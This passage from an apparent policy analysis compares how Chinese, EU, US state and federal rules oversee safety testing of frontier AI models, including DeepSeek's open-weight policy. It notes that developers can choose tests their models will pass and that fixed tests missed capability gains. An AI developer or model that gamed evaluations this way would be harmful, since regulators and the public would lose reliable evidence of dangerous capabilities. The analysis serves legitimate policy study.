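Some Chinese legal experts want a written system instead. At a roundtable in May, summarized in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could supply them only within China. This plan would at least require someone to examine a model before its weights were public, but whether the examination detected dangerous capabilities would depend on what the security review tested.

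### How much do Western rules leave to developers?

Defenders of China's approach can also point out that American and European developers largely judge their own models. This is clearly true in California. Illinois requires outside auditors, but they will check whether a company complies with the law, not whether its model is safe.

The EU's Code also lets a developer set out the level of risk it considers acceptable. A company with a launch date has a reason to choose tests that its model will pass, or to stop testing once the results are good enough. But fixed tests wouldn't remove the need for judgement. Anthropic found that its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its unreleased Model 2, and a legal standard based on those tests would have missed them too.

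The European Commission has more power to check the developer's judgement, because it can test the model itself and order changes. Its small staff can't do this for every model, but a developer that hides a bad result still risks being found out. California can't test models itself, although it can penalise a developer that lies about catastrophic risk. The federal benchmark goes further in one respect, because the government writes the test, but it applies only to developers that agree to take it.

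DeepSeek's policy resembles the European Code in the four risks it covers and in its concern with models stripped of their filters. But if DeepSeek abandoned the policy, China's filing rules wouldn't require it to keep testing its models for cyberattack capabilities. The EU's rules would require this if DeepSeek's next open model were above the systemic-risk threshold, because putting the weights in a public repository can place the model on the European market. The Commission would then have to enforce that duty against a company in China.
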